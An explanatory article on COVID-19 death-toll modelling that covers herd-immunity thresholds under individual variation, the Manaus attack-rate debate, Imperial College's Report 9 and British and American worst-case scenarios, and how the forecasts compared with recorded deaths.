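Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022) derived a more general formula in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*. They measured how much people differ by the coefficient of variation, ν, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is zero if everyone is the same. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution (a common skewed curve in which most people are below average and a few are far above it), the threshold is

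1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + ν²))

If people instead differ in their number of contacts, ν² becomes 2ν². Variation in contacts has a stronger effect because people with many contacts are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on. The table applies these formulas, and the matching final-size equation for susceptibility, to an R0 of 2.4.

| ν | Threshold, susceptibility varies | Final size, susceptibility varies | Threshold, contacts vary |
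|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 9% |

Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold*, found that differences in susceptibility reduce the threshold and the final size of the epidemic by nearly the same factor, as if part of the population had been immune from the start. Infections still overshoot the threshold, so multiplying the threshold by the IFR still gives too low a death toll. When ν is 1, the epidemic ends after 58% of people have been infected, the same share at which it peaks in the basic model.

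These formulas still assume that people meet at random. *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023) instead models networks of lasting contacts and finds that herd immunity then works in a fundamentally different way. Infection passes between acquaintances, so immune people end up clustered together, and part of their immunity goes to protecting people who are already immune.

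### Estimating the variation from deaths

The table shows that an uncontrolled epidemic could infect anywhere from 28% to 88% of people, depending on how much people vary, which is very hard to measure. Gabriela Gomes, a mathematician at the University of Strathclyde, tried to infer this variation from the shape of the epidemic. Early in 2020, the virus spread at a rate set by R0. If deaths then levelled off sooner than the basic model predicts, strong variation between people could be the reason.

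Gomes and nine colleagues posted a first version of their paper in May 2020, estimating that the threshold could be as low as 20%. The opinion article *COVID-19*, which opposed lockdowns, cited thresholds of 10% to 20% from models fitted to real outbreaks. Gomes said in June that hard-hit regions such as Madrid might be close to herd immunity. A few weeks earlier, blood tests had found antibodies in little more than 10% of Madrid's population.

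The final version, *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2* (Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), used daily deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 February 2021. The team assumed an IFR of 0.9% and a simple pattern for transmission, which fell before the first lockdown, stayed flat during it, rose in a straight line afterwards and dropped again in later lockdowns. This single pattern represented restrictions, voluntary caution, the seasons and changes in the virus. The team then found the values of R0, the lockdown effects and the coefficient of variation that best reproduced the deaths.

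The best fits had a ν of about 1.5 for susceptibility or 1.1 for contacts, and gave a threshold of between 25% and 29%. Without variation, the same method gave 63% for England and 66% for Scotland, and the fit was much worse. Gomes and colleagues say the amount of variation agrees with surveys of people's contacts. They also say their thresholds apply to the virus of early 2020 and would be higher for more contagious variants.

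Deaths also level off when people change their behaviour. When Gomes and colleagues used only the first wave, their estimate of the threshold depended on what they assumed had happened after the lockdown. It was 34% (interval 25% to 57%) if transmission stayed low until July, and 15% (12% to 17%) if people's contacts were returning to normal over 120 days. The two intervals do not overlap, although both are based on the same deaths. Anyone using the method in the summer of 2020 would have needed to know how fast behaviour was returning to normal to estimate how much immunity there was.

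### The 262,000 deaths and the objections

A preprint applied the same idea to 11 European countries. Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London had earlier fitted a model without individual variation to deaths up to 4 May 2020 and concluded that lockdowns greatly reduced transmission. When the preprint allowed people to differ in susceptibility or contacts, the number of deaths expected without any intervention fell from 3.2 million to 262,000. If that is right, the epidemic receded mainly because immunity grew, and lockdowns had little effect. The preprint estimated an average herd-immunity threshold of 15%, assuming an IFR of 0.3%.

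The preprint's model fitted the data better than the basic model and predicted deaths 14 days ahead more accurately. Neither result is strong evidence that immunity bent the curve downwards. A model with variation has an extra way to bend the curve, so it will fit better whether the real curve bent because of immunity or because of caution that the model left out. The 14-day test is also easier than it sounds, because deaths lag about 20 days behind infections. Most people who would die in those two weeks had therefore already caught the virus when the prediction began.

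An IFR of 0.3% is also low for western Europe. Gomes and colleagues used 0.9% for England and Scotland. A higher IFR implies fewer infections for the same number of deaths, which lowers the estimated threshold further. At 0.9%, the threshold would be roughly 5%. That is hard to reconcile with data from Sweden, one of the 11 countries. Carlsson and colleagues report that about 11% of people in the Stockholm region had been infected after the first wave, and about 22% by February 2021.

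Sweden had relatively loose rules, and Carlsson and colleagues read its figures as evidence for variation. The first wave stopped far short of the 30% that a well-known Swedish model implied, even though that model assumed large cuts in contacts. But Carlsson and colleagues grant that voluntary caution could also explain the gap. Models without blood tests could badly misjudge the number of infections. One put the infected share in Stockholm at 26% by 1 May 2020. At about that time, according to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread* (2020), the national health authority expected herd immunity to be near in May, but it did not arrive in May or June.

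The most important objection is that variation lowers the threshold permanently only if the same people stay at high risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that being in a bar is not a lasting enough trait to count. Someone who goes out every night in March may stay at home in October, while a cautious neighbour starts to go out again. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*. They described variation by an "immunity factor", λ, which replaces 1 + ν² in the threshold formula. They estimated a λ of 4 to 5 from the first wave in New York, Chicago and several American states, and about 2 from studies of people's lasting contact patterns.

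With an R0 of 2.4, a λ of 4 to 5 gives a threshold between 16% and 20%, while a λ of 2 gives 35%. Tkachenko and colleagues concluded that places like New York had reached only a "transient collective immunity". The people who were most socially active in the spring had mostly caught the virus, which was enough to stop the first wave. But this immunity wears off as other people become active, and the researchers expected more waves even in the hardest-hit cities.

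Gomes and colleagues can answer that shifting social habits should make the variation look smaller over a longer period, yet their English and Scottish estimates were similar with one wave or two. But the first-wave estimate moved from 34% to 15% with one assumption about behaviour, so its agreement with the later estimate is weaker evidence than it would be if the first-wave estimate were firm.

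Other epidemiologists were doubtful for less technical reasons. Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University pointed out that a threshold of 20% did not fit what was known about influenza and other respiratory viruses. Lipsitch guessed about 50%, and Virginia Pitzer of Yale 40% to 50%. The direction of these guesses seems right. Lasting differences between people do lower the threshold below 1 − 1/R0, but figures of 10% to 20% probably come from treating a temporary change in behaviour as permanent protection. The twelvefold cut in deaths depends on the same mistake.

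### Manaus

Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, had an epidemic that was unusually close to uncontrolled. The city confirmed its first case on 13 March 2020, and by early May it had four and a half times its normal number of deaths. New cases then fell for months, even as the authorities relaxed restrictions.

*Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2020) used stored samples from blood donors in Manaus to estimate the attack rate, which is the share of a population that an epidemic infects. After correction for test errors, 52.5% of donors had antibodies in June. The share testing positive then fell to 25.8% in October because the test stopped detecting older infections. To correct for this, Buss and colleagues assumed that Manaus had few new infections in July and August, and attributed any decline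 in those months to fading antibodies. They estimated how fast antibodies faded and added back the infections the test had missed. This raised the estimated attack rate to 66% in July and 76% (interval 67% to 98%) in October.

Even 76% is less than the final size of 89% to 94% that the basic model gives for an R0 of 2.5 to 3.0. Buss and colleagues suggested that uneven mixing, restrictions and changes in behaviour could explain the difference. But 76% is far more than the threshold of 10% to 20% that some models had estimated, and overshoot could hardly explain so large a difference.

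Critics of the 76% figure point out that blood donors are not a random sample. They are between 16 and 69 years old, most of those in Manaus were men, and the blood bank turned away people with symptoms. A household survey in June found antibodies in only 14% of people, although it tested just 250 residents and used a less sensitive test. Buss and colleagues checked their estimate by dividing deaths by infections in each age group, and the resulting IFRs were close to those from São Paulo and China. If the donor samples had overstated infections several-fold, the IFRs in Manaus should have been several times too low, unless the city had also missed a great many deaths.

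Other methods point to a smaller first wave. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* estimates infections from deaths, and its estimate reaches 77% only in May 2021, after a second wave. Even that may be too high, because hospitals across the state sent their sickest patients to Manaus, where some of them died. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, reproduced the two waves with attack rates of 30% and 40%. *Epidemiology of COVID-19 after Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 Gamma Variant, Brazilian Amazon, 2020–2021* reports a survey of the general population in Mâncio Lima, another Amazon town, which put the infected share at 39% after the first wave and 65% after the second. The survey can't establish how many people were infected in Manaus, but it avoids the problem of relying on blood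 donors.

Nguyen and colleagues used the donor data to test the theory of overshoot. They estimated an R0 of 2.3, for which the basic model predicts an overshoot of 29%. In the data, 36% of people had caught the virus when the epidemic peaked in late April, and another 30% caught it by mid-August. The predicted overshoot is close to the observed one because two errors in the model cancel out. The model predicts that 57% of people are infected by the peak and 86% by the end, and both figures are about 20 percentage points too high. The share infected at the peak is also very uncertain. Buss and colleagues estimated that between 5% and 46% of people had caught the virus when transmission began to fall. Restrictions had started a month earlier, so nobody can infer a herd-immunity threshold from the Manaus curve.

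### The second wave

Infections in Manaus surged again from November 2020. *Deciphering Multifactorial Correlations of COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality in the Brazilian Amazon* reports that in January 2021, deaths in Amazonas, the surrounding state, were almost double the 1,615 in May 2020, and the health system collapsed. A new variant, Gamma, made up 87% of infections in January 2021, according to *Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022).

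If 76% of people had been fully immune, each case of the original virus would have infected only 0.6 to 0.7 others, and no wave could have grown. Imperfect immunity or a more contagious variant could still have caused the second wave, so it did not prove, as many commentators thought, that the donor estimate was wrong or that herd immunity was a myth. With an R0 of 3, infections start growing again if a past infection prevents less than 88% of new ones. Even with perfect immunity, a variant 50% more contagious would make infections grow, though only slowly. If the variant was 50% more contagious and past infection prevented 80% of new infections, each case would infect about 1.8 others, enough for a large wave.

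Evidence on reinfection in Manaus is limited. Wei and colleagues quote an early version of the study by Prete's team, which found that 8 to 33 of 238 repeat donors (3% to 14%) had probably caught the virus twice by March 2021. Wei and colleagues were unsure whether this many reinfections could explain the second wave, and their own explanation relies on the first wave being smaller.

The second wave may also have involved fewer infections than its deaths suggest. For *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025) followed 6,734 donors and looked for sharp rises in antibodies between donations. They estimated about four times as many suspected COVID-19 hospital cases per infection at the second peak as at the first. If so, twice the deaths could have come from about half the infections, which would make a high attack rate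 in 2020 more plausible. The factor of four is probably too high, because they counted infections only among people they estimated had not had the virus before, which leaves out reinfections, and they did not allow for fading antibodies. The evidence from Manaus shows that a first wave can infect around half of a city or more, but not whether the right figure for October 2020 is 50% or 76%.

### Why the threshold moves

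The formula 1 − 1/R0 gives a fixed number only if R0 is fixed and immunity is complete and permanent. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warned that the threshold depended critically on how well and for how long infection protects people, which nobody knew for a new virus.

A variant that raises R0 from 2.4 to 3.6 raises the threshold from 58% to 72%. If past infection also prevents only 80% of new infections, the share of people who must have had the virus is 72% divided by 0.8, or 90%. With a more contagious variant or weaker protection, the required share can exceed 100%, and then past infections alone can't reach the threshold. Similarly, Gomes and colleagues point out that random vaccination can reach the threshold only if the vaccine prevents at least 67% of infections when R0 is 3, or 80% when it is 5.

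Reinfection also undermines the final-size equation, which assumes that each person catches the virus at most once. Over several years, the number of infections can exceed the number of people. An estimate such as 88% of the population multiplied by the IFR therefore applies only to a single wave of one strain in a population with no earlier immunity. To estimate deaths in later waves, modellers also need to know how many infections are repeats and how often those kill, which neither formula provides.

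## Best-case and worst-case scenarios

Multiplying an infection fatality rate (IFR) by the number of people expected to catch a disease gives a single estimate of deaths. Modellers produce a range by changing these inputs and what they assume people and governments will do about the disease. The best-known example from 2020 is Imperial College London's Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March. Its most quoted figures are 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, but its tables also include British estimates as low as 5,600.

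### How Report 9 produced its death tolls

Ferguson and colleagues adapted an individual-based simulation developed for influenza planning. It followed each member of an artificial population separately, whereas the standard model only tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each simulated person belonged to a household, and many also went to a school or workplace. The team used census data for ages and household sizes, and other records for class sizes, workplaces and commuting distances. Infected people could pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where they were more likely to infect people who lived nearby. About a third of infections happened in each setting.

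The team set the basic reproduction number (R0) at 2.4, which fitted the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that an average of 6.5 days passed between one person's infection and the infections that person caused, and that people who recovered stayed immune. They adjusted the number of early infections in each country until the simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

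For the risk of death, they took the estimates by age that Verity and colleagues had derived from Chinese data, and adjusted them because some age groups catch the virus more often than others. The resulting IFRs ran from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over. For the British population as a whole, this gave 0.9%, with a 95% credible interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model's assumptions are right.)

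When nobody in the simulation responded to the virus, 81% of people caught it, and daily deaths peaked after about three months. The final-size equation gives 88% for the same R0. The simulated figure is probably lower because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus.

Anyone can check the totals by multiplying population, share infected and IFR:

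Great Britain: 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 = 474,000

United States: 330 million × 0.81 × 0.009 = 2,406,000

The British product is 7% below the published 510,000, and rounding could explain most of that. An IFR of 0.949%, for example, rounds to 0.9% but gives 500,000 deaths. The American product is 9% too high because the 0.9% applies to Britain, which has an older population. By the team's figures, shifting 1% of the population from their twenties to over 80 would raise the IFR by about 0.09 percentage points. The published American toll implies an IFR of about 0.82%, so a fairly small difference in age is enough to explain the gap.

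Ferguson and colleagues gave no interval around their estimate of 510,000 British deaths, but a range can be calculated from their inputs. Changing only the IFR, from 0.4% to 1.4%, raises the estimate 3.5-fold, from about 230,000 to 790,000. Changing only R0, from 2.0 to 2.6, raises it 1.3-fold, from 410,000 to 550,000. R0 matters less because an uncontrolled epidemic infects most people at any of these values. The estimate ranges from about 180,000 deaths with both inputs at their lowest values to about 860,000 with both at their highest.

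### What the 510,000 leaves out

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumes that the government imposes no controls and nobody changes their behaviour spontaneously. Ferguson and colleagues called this "unlikely" in the sentence that introduces the result, and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders. They did not estimate how many deaths such caution would prevent, so Report 9 has no scenario in which people are careful but the government does nothing. A researcher would need that scenario to work out how many deaths the restrictions themselves prevented.

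The toll also leaves out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, although the simulated demand for intensive care peaked at more than 30 times the supply. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical patients would die even with treatment. By a rough calculation from these figures, if all the critical patients died instead, the IFR would rise from 0.9% to about 1.6%, and the British toll to about 880,000. Neither omission is small, and they bias the toll in opposite directions.

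Ferguson and colleagues did not model economic effects either. They noted that suppressing the virus would have "enormous social and economic costs", which might themselves damage people's health. Report 9 therefore estimates only one of the two tolls that governments were weighing, the deaths from the virus.

### Mitigation and suppression

The rest of Report 9 compares two responses. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets immunity build up through infection. Suppression shrinks the epidemic by bringing the average number of people each case infects below one and keeping it there until a vaccine arrives.

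In the best mitigation scenario, people with symptoms isolated, their households quarantined, and people over 70 reduced their contacts. The measures lasted three months, or four for people over 70. British deaths fell by about half, to 258,000, and American deaths to between 1.1 and 1.2 million. Demand for intensive care fell by two-thirds but was still at least eight times what British hospitals could provide.

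Adding restrictions for the same three months raised the death toll. When the team added school and university closures to the package, deaths fell by only about 30% instead of 49%. When they replaced the distancing of older people with distancing for everyone, deaths fell by 13% to 19%. As in the simulations by Britton and colleagues, stronger measures led to a larger second wave.

Suppressing the virus would mean bringing restrictions back whenever infections returned. In these scenarios, isolation and household quarantine stayed in place for two years. Distancing for everyone began when weekly new cases in intensive care passed a trigger level, and stopped when they fell to a quarter of that level. School closures, in the packages that included them, followed the same rule. The team tried triggers from 60 to 400 cases. The table gives British deaths over the two years, with ranges covering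 the different triggers.

| R0 | No response | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | The same plus school closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

The policy response affects the death toll far more than the inputs do. With R0 fixed at 2.4, the highest toll is almost 60 times the lowest. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by a third in an uncontrolled epidemic, but roughly doubles them in most of the suppression scenarios, because a more contagious virus can spread widely during even a short gap in the restrictions. The lowest tolls depend on people accepting instructions to keep their distance for most of two years. With all the measures and an R0 of 2.4, distancing was in force between 71% and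 78% of the time.

### The British "reasonable worst case"

British officials have planned for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario" since at least 2009. Birch (2021) explains in *Science and policy in extremis* that it is supposed to describe "the worst that might realistically happen", leaving out possibilities so remote that preparing for them would waste resources. SAGE, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, told Parliament in 2010 that planners who prepared for this scenario would have a high probability of coping with whatever happened.

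SAGE adapted its first scenario for COVID-19 from one for influenza. It assumed that 80% of people would catch the virus within about nine weeks and that 1% of them would die, which gave about 520,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues projected almost the same toll in Report 9, even though they used their central estimates for R0 and the IFR. SAGE's scenario was a worst case mainly because it assumed that nothing would stop the epidemic. Its assumptions about the virus were not especially pessimistic. Birch points out that an R0 of 2.4, which appeared in a SAGE draft of 4 March, was near the low end of serious estimates. A January study had estimated 2.7, and a February study had estimated 4.7 to 6.6.

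The modellers on SAGE's subgroup SPI-M-O chose a new worst case on 25 March, two days after the national lockdown began. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) records that they compared models from several universities and took Imperial's because it was the most pessimistic. Infections doubled every 3.3 days in Imperial's model, compared with every four days in Warwick University's. They set R0 at 2.8 but accepted that it could be higher. They also chose an optimistic scenario, in which about 10,000 people would die in the first wave.

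The two scenarios differed mainly in how well people followed the rules. In the worst case, distancing cut contacts outside home and work by 66%, and half of households obeyed quarantine. In the optimistic case, the figures were 90% and 75%. The modellers called these compliance levels subjective and wrote that nobody could yet meaningfully forecast the epidemic. They added that "worst case" and "optimistic" described only the first wave, because a smaller first wave would leave more people to infect in the next one.

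By the summer, politicians and civil servants had more say in the assumptions. SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) states that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, commissioned the scenarios. The modellers rejected one instruction, to assume that people's contacts outside the home were already back to about 70% of normal, because the data showed that they were lower. But they kept the assumption that new measures in mid-September would hold infections steady until the end of October.

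The result, SPI-M-O's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020), gave 85,000 deaths in the United Kingdom between July 2020 and March 2021. This included a 25% addition for care homes but no deaths from a shortage of hospital capacity. Birch finds it remarkable that a worst case assumed effective action by the government that would use it. The action came late and was too weak. On 23 September, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) warned that the epidemic was close to breaching the scenario. According to the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to SPI-M document*, England later exceeded the scenario's numbers of infections and hospital admissions, which shows that a reasonable worst case is not an upper limit.

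It has no stated probability either. The government's web page for SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19, 24 September 2020* includes a note that such scenarios do not cover the full range of outcomes and that "no likelihood is attached" to them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 definition, because excluding events that are too improbable to plan for, or promising a high probability of coping, requires at least a rough idea of how likely the scenario is. SAGE made that judgement but never expressed it as a number.

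### The American planning scenarios

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published sets of inputs for other modellers to use, rather than death tolls. It drew them up with the federal health department's emergency preparedness office. The first version of the CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios*, dated 20 May 2020, had five scenarios. Two used low values for both contagiousness and severity, two used high values, and the fifth was a "current best estimate". None of them allowed for changes in behaviour, and the CDC stated that they were not predictions. It did not say how likely the high and low scenarios were.

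The CDC estimated deaths per person with symptoms. Multiplying this by the share of infected people who develop symptoms converts it to an IFR. The CDC's best estimate was that 0.4% of people with symptoms die and 65% of infected people develop symptoms, which implies an IFR of 0.26%. Its most severe scenario implies an IFR of 0.8%. Both are below the 0.9% in Report 9.

Reporters at the Center for Public Integrity put the CDC's best estimate into a simple epidemic model and got about 500,000 American deaths without further distancing (*Scientists say new, lower CDC estimates of COVID-19's severity are optimistic*). The final-size equation gives about 770,000 with the same R0 and IFR, so one model's death toll can be about 50% higher than another's even when modellers agree on the inputs.

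Several scientists objected that the CDC's worst case was too mild. According to preliminary analyses cited by BuzzFeed News, between 0.86% and 0.93% of infected people in New York City had died, a rate already above that worst case. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told CBS News that the worst case would be "fairly optimistic" even as a best estimate. He also worried that other modellers would feel pressure to adopt the official values, which would spread the same error through many seemingly independent papers.

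The CDC's own revisions support the critics. In the first version of CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios*, in May 2020, the most severe scenario implied an IFR of about 2.6% for people aged 65 and over. In the last update, in March 2021, 2.6% was the lower limit for that age group, with a best estimate of 9% and an upper limit of 27%. Part of the change may come from a new method, which weighted the ages within each group by reported cases, but the shift is large enough to show that the first range was much too narrow.

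### How a scenario becomes a forecast

At a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London explained that a forecast is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, while a scenario holds only under its stated assumptions. Readers can easily confuse the two because both usually appear as a number of deaths and a date.

Modellers add to the confusion through their choice of words. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", which phrases a scenario as a prediction. When someone quotes the number without the condition, readers can't tell that it describes a scenario. Truth or Fiction (2020) reported that on 17 March 2020 a history professor in Utah summarised Report 9 in tweets that thousands of people saw. He stated the condition, that the United States "did absolutely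 nothing", but he raised the 2.2 million deaths to nearly 4 million to allow for a shortage of ventilators. He then extrapolated this to 90 million deaths worldwide, a number that is not in Report 9.

A clearer case of the confusion followed a week later. On 25 March, two days into the lockdown, Ferguson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and "could be substantially lower than that", as The Independent reported. The next day, the Daily Wire, an American news site, said that he had drastically revised his model. That evening, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the virus, told reporters, "They've adjusted that number in the U.K. to 20,000", according to the Washington Examiner (2020). She described the change as a drop from half a million.

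Ferguson expected 500,000 deaths without restrictions and 20,000 with them, so the lower figure was not a revision of the higher one. He replied that his estimates of lethality were unchanged and that Britain could still see up to about 500,000 deaths without the restrictions. He had revised only one input, R0, which he raised to just over three, and this made the uncontrolled scenario worse.

The lower number had also appeared before. National Review pointed out that Report 9 contained scenarios with fewer than 20,000 deaths. The Herald reported that the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had told members of Parliament before the lockdown that keeping deaths below 20,000 would be a "good outcome".

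Ferguson had moved from describing scenarios to making a forecast. According to AIER, a free-market think tank, turning the scenarios of Report 9 into a prediction requires deciding which combination of R0, restrictions and triggers most resembles the real world, or giving each combination a probability. The lockdown let Ferguson make that choice, so "unlikely to exceed 20,000" was a forecast that later events could prove wrong. It was proved wrong when the official British death toll passed that figure, reaching 41,650 by 1 September. Those deaths did not disprove the 510,000 figure, because the condition it assumed never came true.

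Birx used the scenarios more carefully on 31 March. She showed reporters a chart with what she called a "blue mountain" of up to 2.2 million deaths if the virus spread uncontrolled (Michigan Public, 2020). She compared this with a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths under strict distancing (Axios, *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths*, 2020). President Trump had dropped his plan to reopen the economy by Easter because of the larger figure, according to a Reuters story quoted in KFF Health News' *Trump Warns That 'Hard Days Lie Ahead'*.

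### Arguments for and against worst cases

Worst cases are most useful for decisions about capacity. A hospital that has prepared for 6,000 intensive care patients can also treat 2,000, but the reverse isn't true. Modellers can also produce worst cases when they know too little to forecast. John Beddington, Britain's chief scientific adviser during the 2009 influenza pandemic, argued in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* that scenarios are the most informative analysis when many inputs are unknown.

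Choosing a policy may not require an accurate estimate of deaths either. Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of policies barely changed when they varied the IFR between 0.25% and 1.0%. Even if intensive care needs had been a quarter of what they assumed, their best mitigation scenario would still have required about twice the available beds. In this respect, the case for stronger measures was more certain than the estimated number of deaths.

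Critics reply that the numbers frightened people into accepting extreme measures. Vikram Patel, a professor of public health at Harvard, wrote that modellers' "estimates of mountains of dead bodies" had fuelled panic, and that none of the early models had acknowledged their huge assumptions. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that good modellers did state their assumptions, but grants that they could have said outright that the worst case would never occur. Patel is wrong about Report 9, which states its main assumptions and calls the uncontrolled scenario unlikely, but he has a better point about how the figures reached the public.

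The modellers also argued that a dire estimate can prevent itself from coming true, because people who hear it become more careful. This is a reason to publish worst-case estimates, but it also makes them hard to test. If deaths stay low, the modellers can credit the warning, and their critics can say the danger never existed.

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects instead that planning for a worst case can lead to the wrong strategy. In early March 2020, SAGE assumed that no vaccine or effective contact tracing would arrive in time and that restrictions could last 17 weeks at most. Under those assumptions, suppressing the virus in the spring would only postpone the epidemic to the autumn, when hospitals are busier. SAGE therefore advised against the strictest measures until 16 March. In the milder case where a vaccine was possible, suppressing the virus until it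 arrived was a much better choice, so preparing for the worst case did not prepare the country for the milder one.

Birch argues that the epidemic SAGE had been prepared to accept in the summer would have been much larger than Britain's terrible second wave that winter, which infected far too few people to produce herd immunity. He therefore doesn't think the second wave vindicates SAGE. He recommends that governments use the most pessimistic credible value for every input when they want to know how bad things could get, but consider a wide range of scenarios when they choose a strategy. He also recommends that advisers say under what circumstances people would regret following their advice. He doesn't think advisers need to give each scenario a probability, and doubts that they could have done so in March 2020.

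He may be right about choosing between policies that work in most scenarios, but the missing probability is a serious gap when comparing epidemic deaths with recession deaths. Suppose that an epidemic without restrictions would cause either 510,000 deaths, if nobody reacts to the virus, or 50,000, if people protect themselves. The expected toll would be 73,000 if the worse outcome had a 5% chance, and 280,000 if it had a 50% chance. Neither Report 9 nor the government's planning papers gives any basis for choosing between those percentages.

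## How epidemic death estimates compared with what happened

Report 9 gave no probabilities for its death tolls, but researchers later estimated some by running its computer code with thousands of different inputs. Others compared forecasts with the deaths that followed. Forecasts for the next few weeks were fairly accurate, but estimates for a whole epidemic were often several times too high or too low, mostly because forecasters misjudged how many people would catch the disease.

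### Testing the code behind Report 9

An international team led by University College London and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, tested CovidSim, the public version of the Report 9 code. The study's first author was Wouter Edeling (CWI, 2021). CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which don't matter for COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial modellers, Edeling's team varied 60 of them, then limited the final analysis to the 19 that mattered most. They chose a range for each input, treated every value in it as equally likely, and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

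Both scenarios came from Report 9 and combined isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone and school closures. In the stricter one, R0 was 2.4 and the on-off measures began once hospitals had 60 new intensive care cases a week. In the looser one, R0 was 2.6 and the measures began at 400 cases a week.

The inputs typically varied by about 20% around their averages. The predicted death tolls varied by about 39% in the looser scenario and 61% in the stricter one, so the code amplified the uncertainty two to three times. Report 9 published a toll of 8,700 for the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a small share of runs reached five to six times the published figure. The stricter scenario was probably more uncertain because a small weakness in tight restrictions can let an epidemic start growing again.

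Three inputs explained about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the effect of distancing on contacts. The first is a property of the virus, but as CWI points out, the other two depend on human behaviour, which governments can influence.

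Most of the deaths that Britain recorded fell outside even these wide ranges. The predicted deaths were clearly too low in the stricter scenario and closer in the looser one. In both scenarios the epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that it had started earlier than Ferguson and colleagues assumed. Edeling's team kept R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario and could not change the form of the model, so they measured only the uncertainty from the parameters they varied, and the full uncertainty must be larger.

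Edeling's team did not think this discredited Report 9, and stressed that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed that the results from their inputs would match the deaths of the following months. The report's main message was that governments would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The team objected to presenting single figures. A minister who saw only the published run of the looser scenario might expect 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, even though the same code could reach that number in under 200 days with other reasonable inputs.

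### The first American forecasts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose forecast Deaton quoted, was trying to predict what would happen. On 26 March 2020 it forecast 81,114 American deaths in the first wave, with an interval of 38,242 to 162,106. A later release raised this to 93,531, according to a statement that the news site Manchester Ink Link reprinted. Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths* reported that by 9 April the forecast had fallen to about 60,400 deaths through early August.

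The United States passed 60,000 deaths on 29 April, more than three months earlier than forecast. The institute's new forecast was 72,860 deaths by 4 August, according to KFF Health News. About 2,000 people were dying each day, and at that rate the country would pass the new figure in under a week. By 4 August the toll was roughly 155,000, more than double either of the last two forecasts. The interval from 26 March just contained that toll, but its upper bound was four times its lower bound.

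The developers of the first IHME model fitted a curve to death counts instead of simulating infection, as Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) explain in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The developers chose this method partly because they distrusted models in which everyone mixes at random and millions of Americans die. But their curve fell about as quickly as it rose, while real deaths declined much more slowly. Their uncertainty intervals were also too narrow, because they fitted cumulative deaths as if each day's error were independent of the last, even though each day's total includes the previous day's.

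*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compares four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the forecasts came within 10% of the recorded figure, and no model was clearly better than the others. IHME's forecasts of intensive care use only began to match actual use in early May, after the wave had started to recede and hospitals needed the forecasts less.

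### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

The best evidence on short-range forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in US states and territories, mostly one to four weeks ahead. It covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021.

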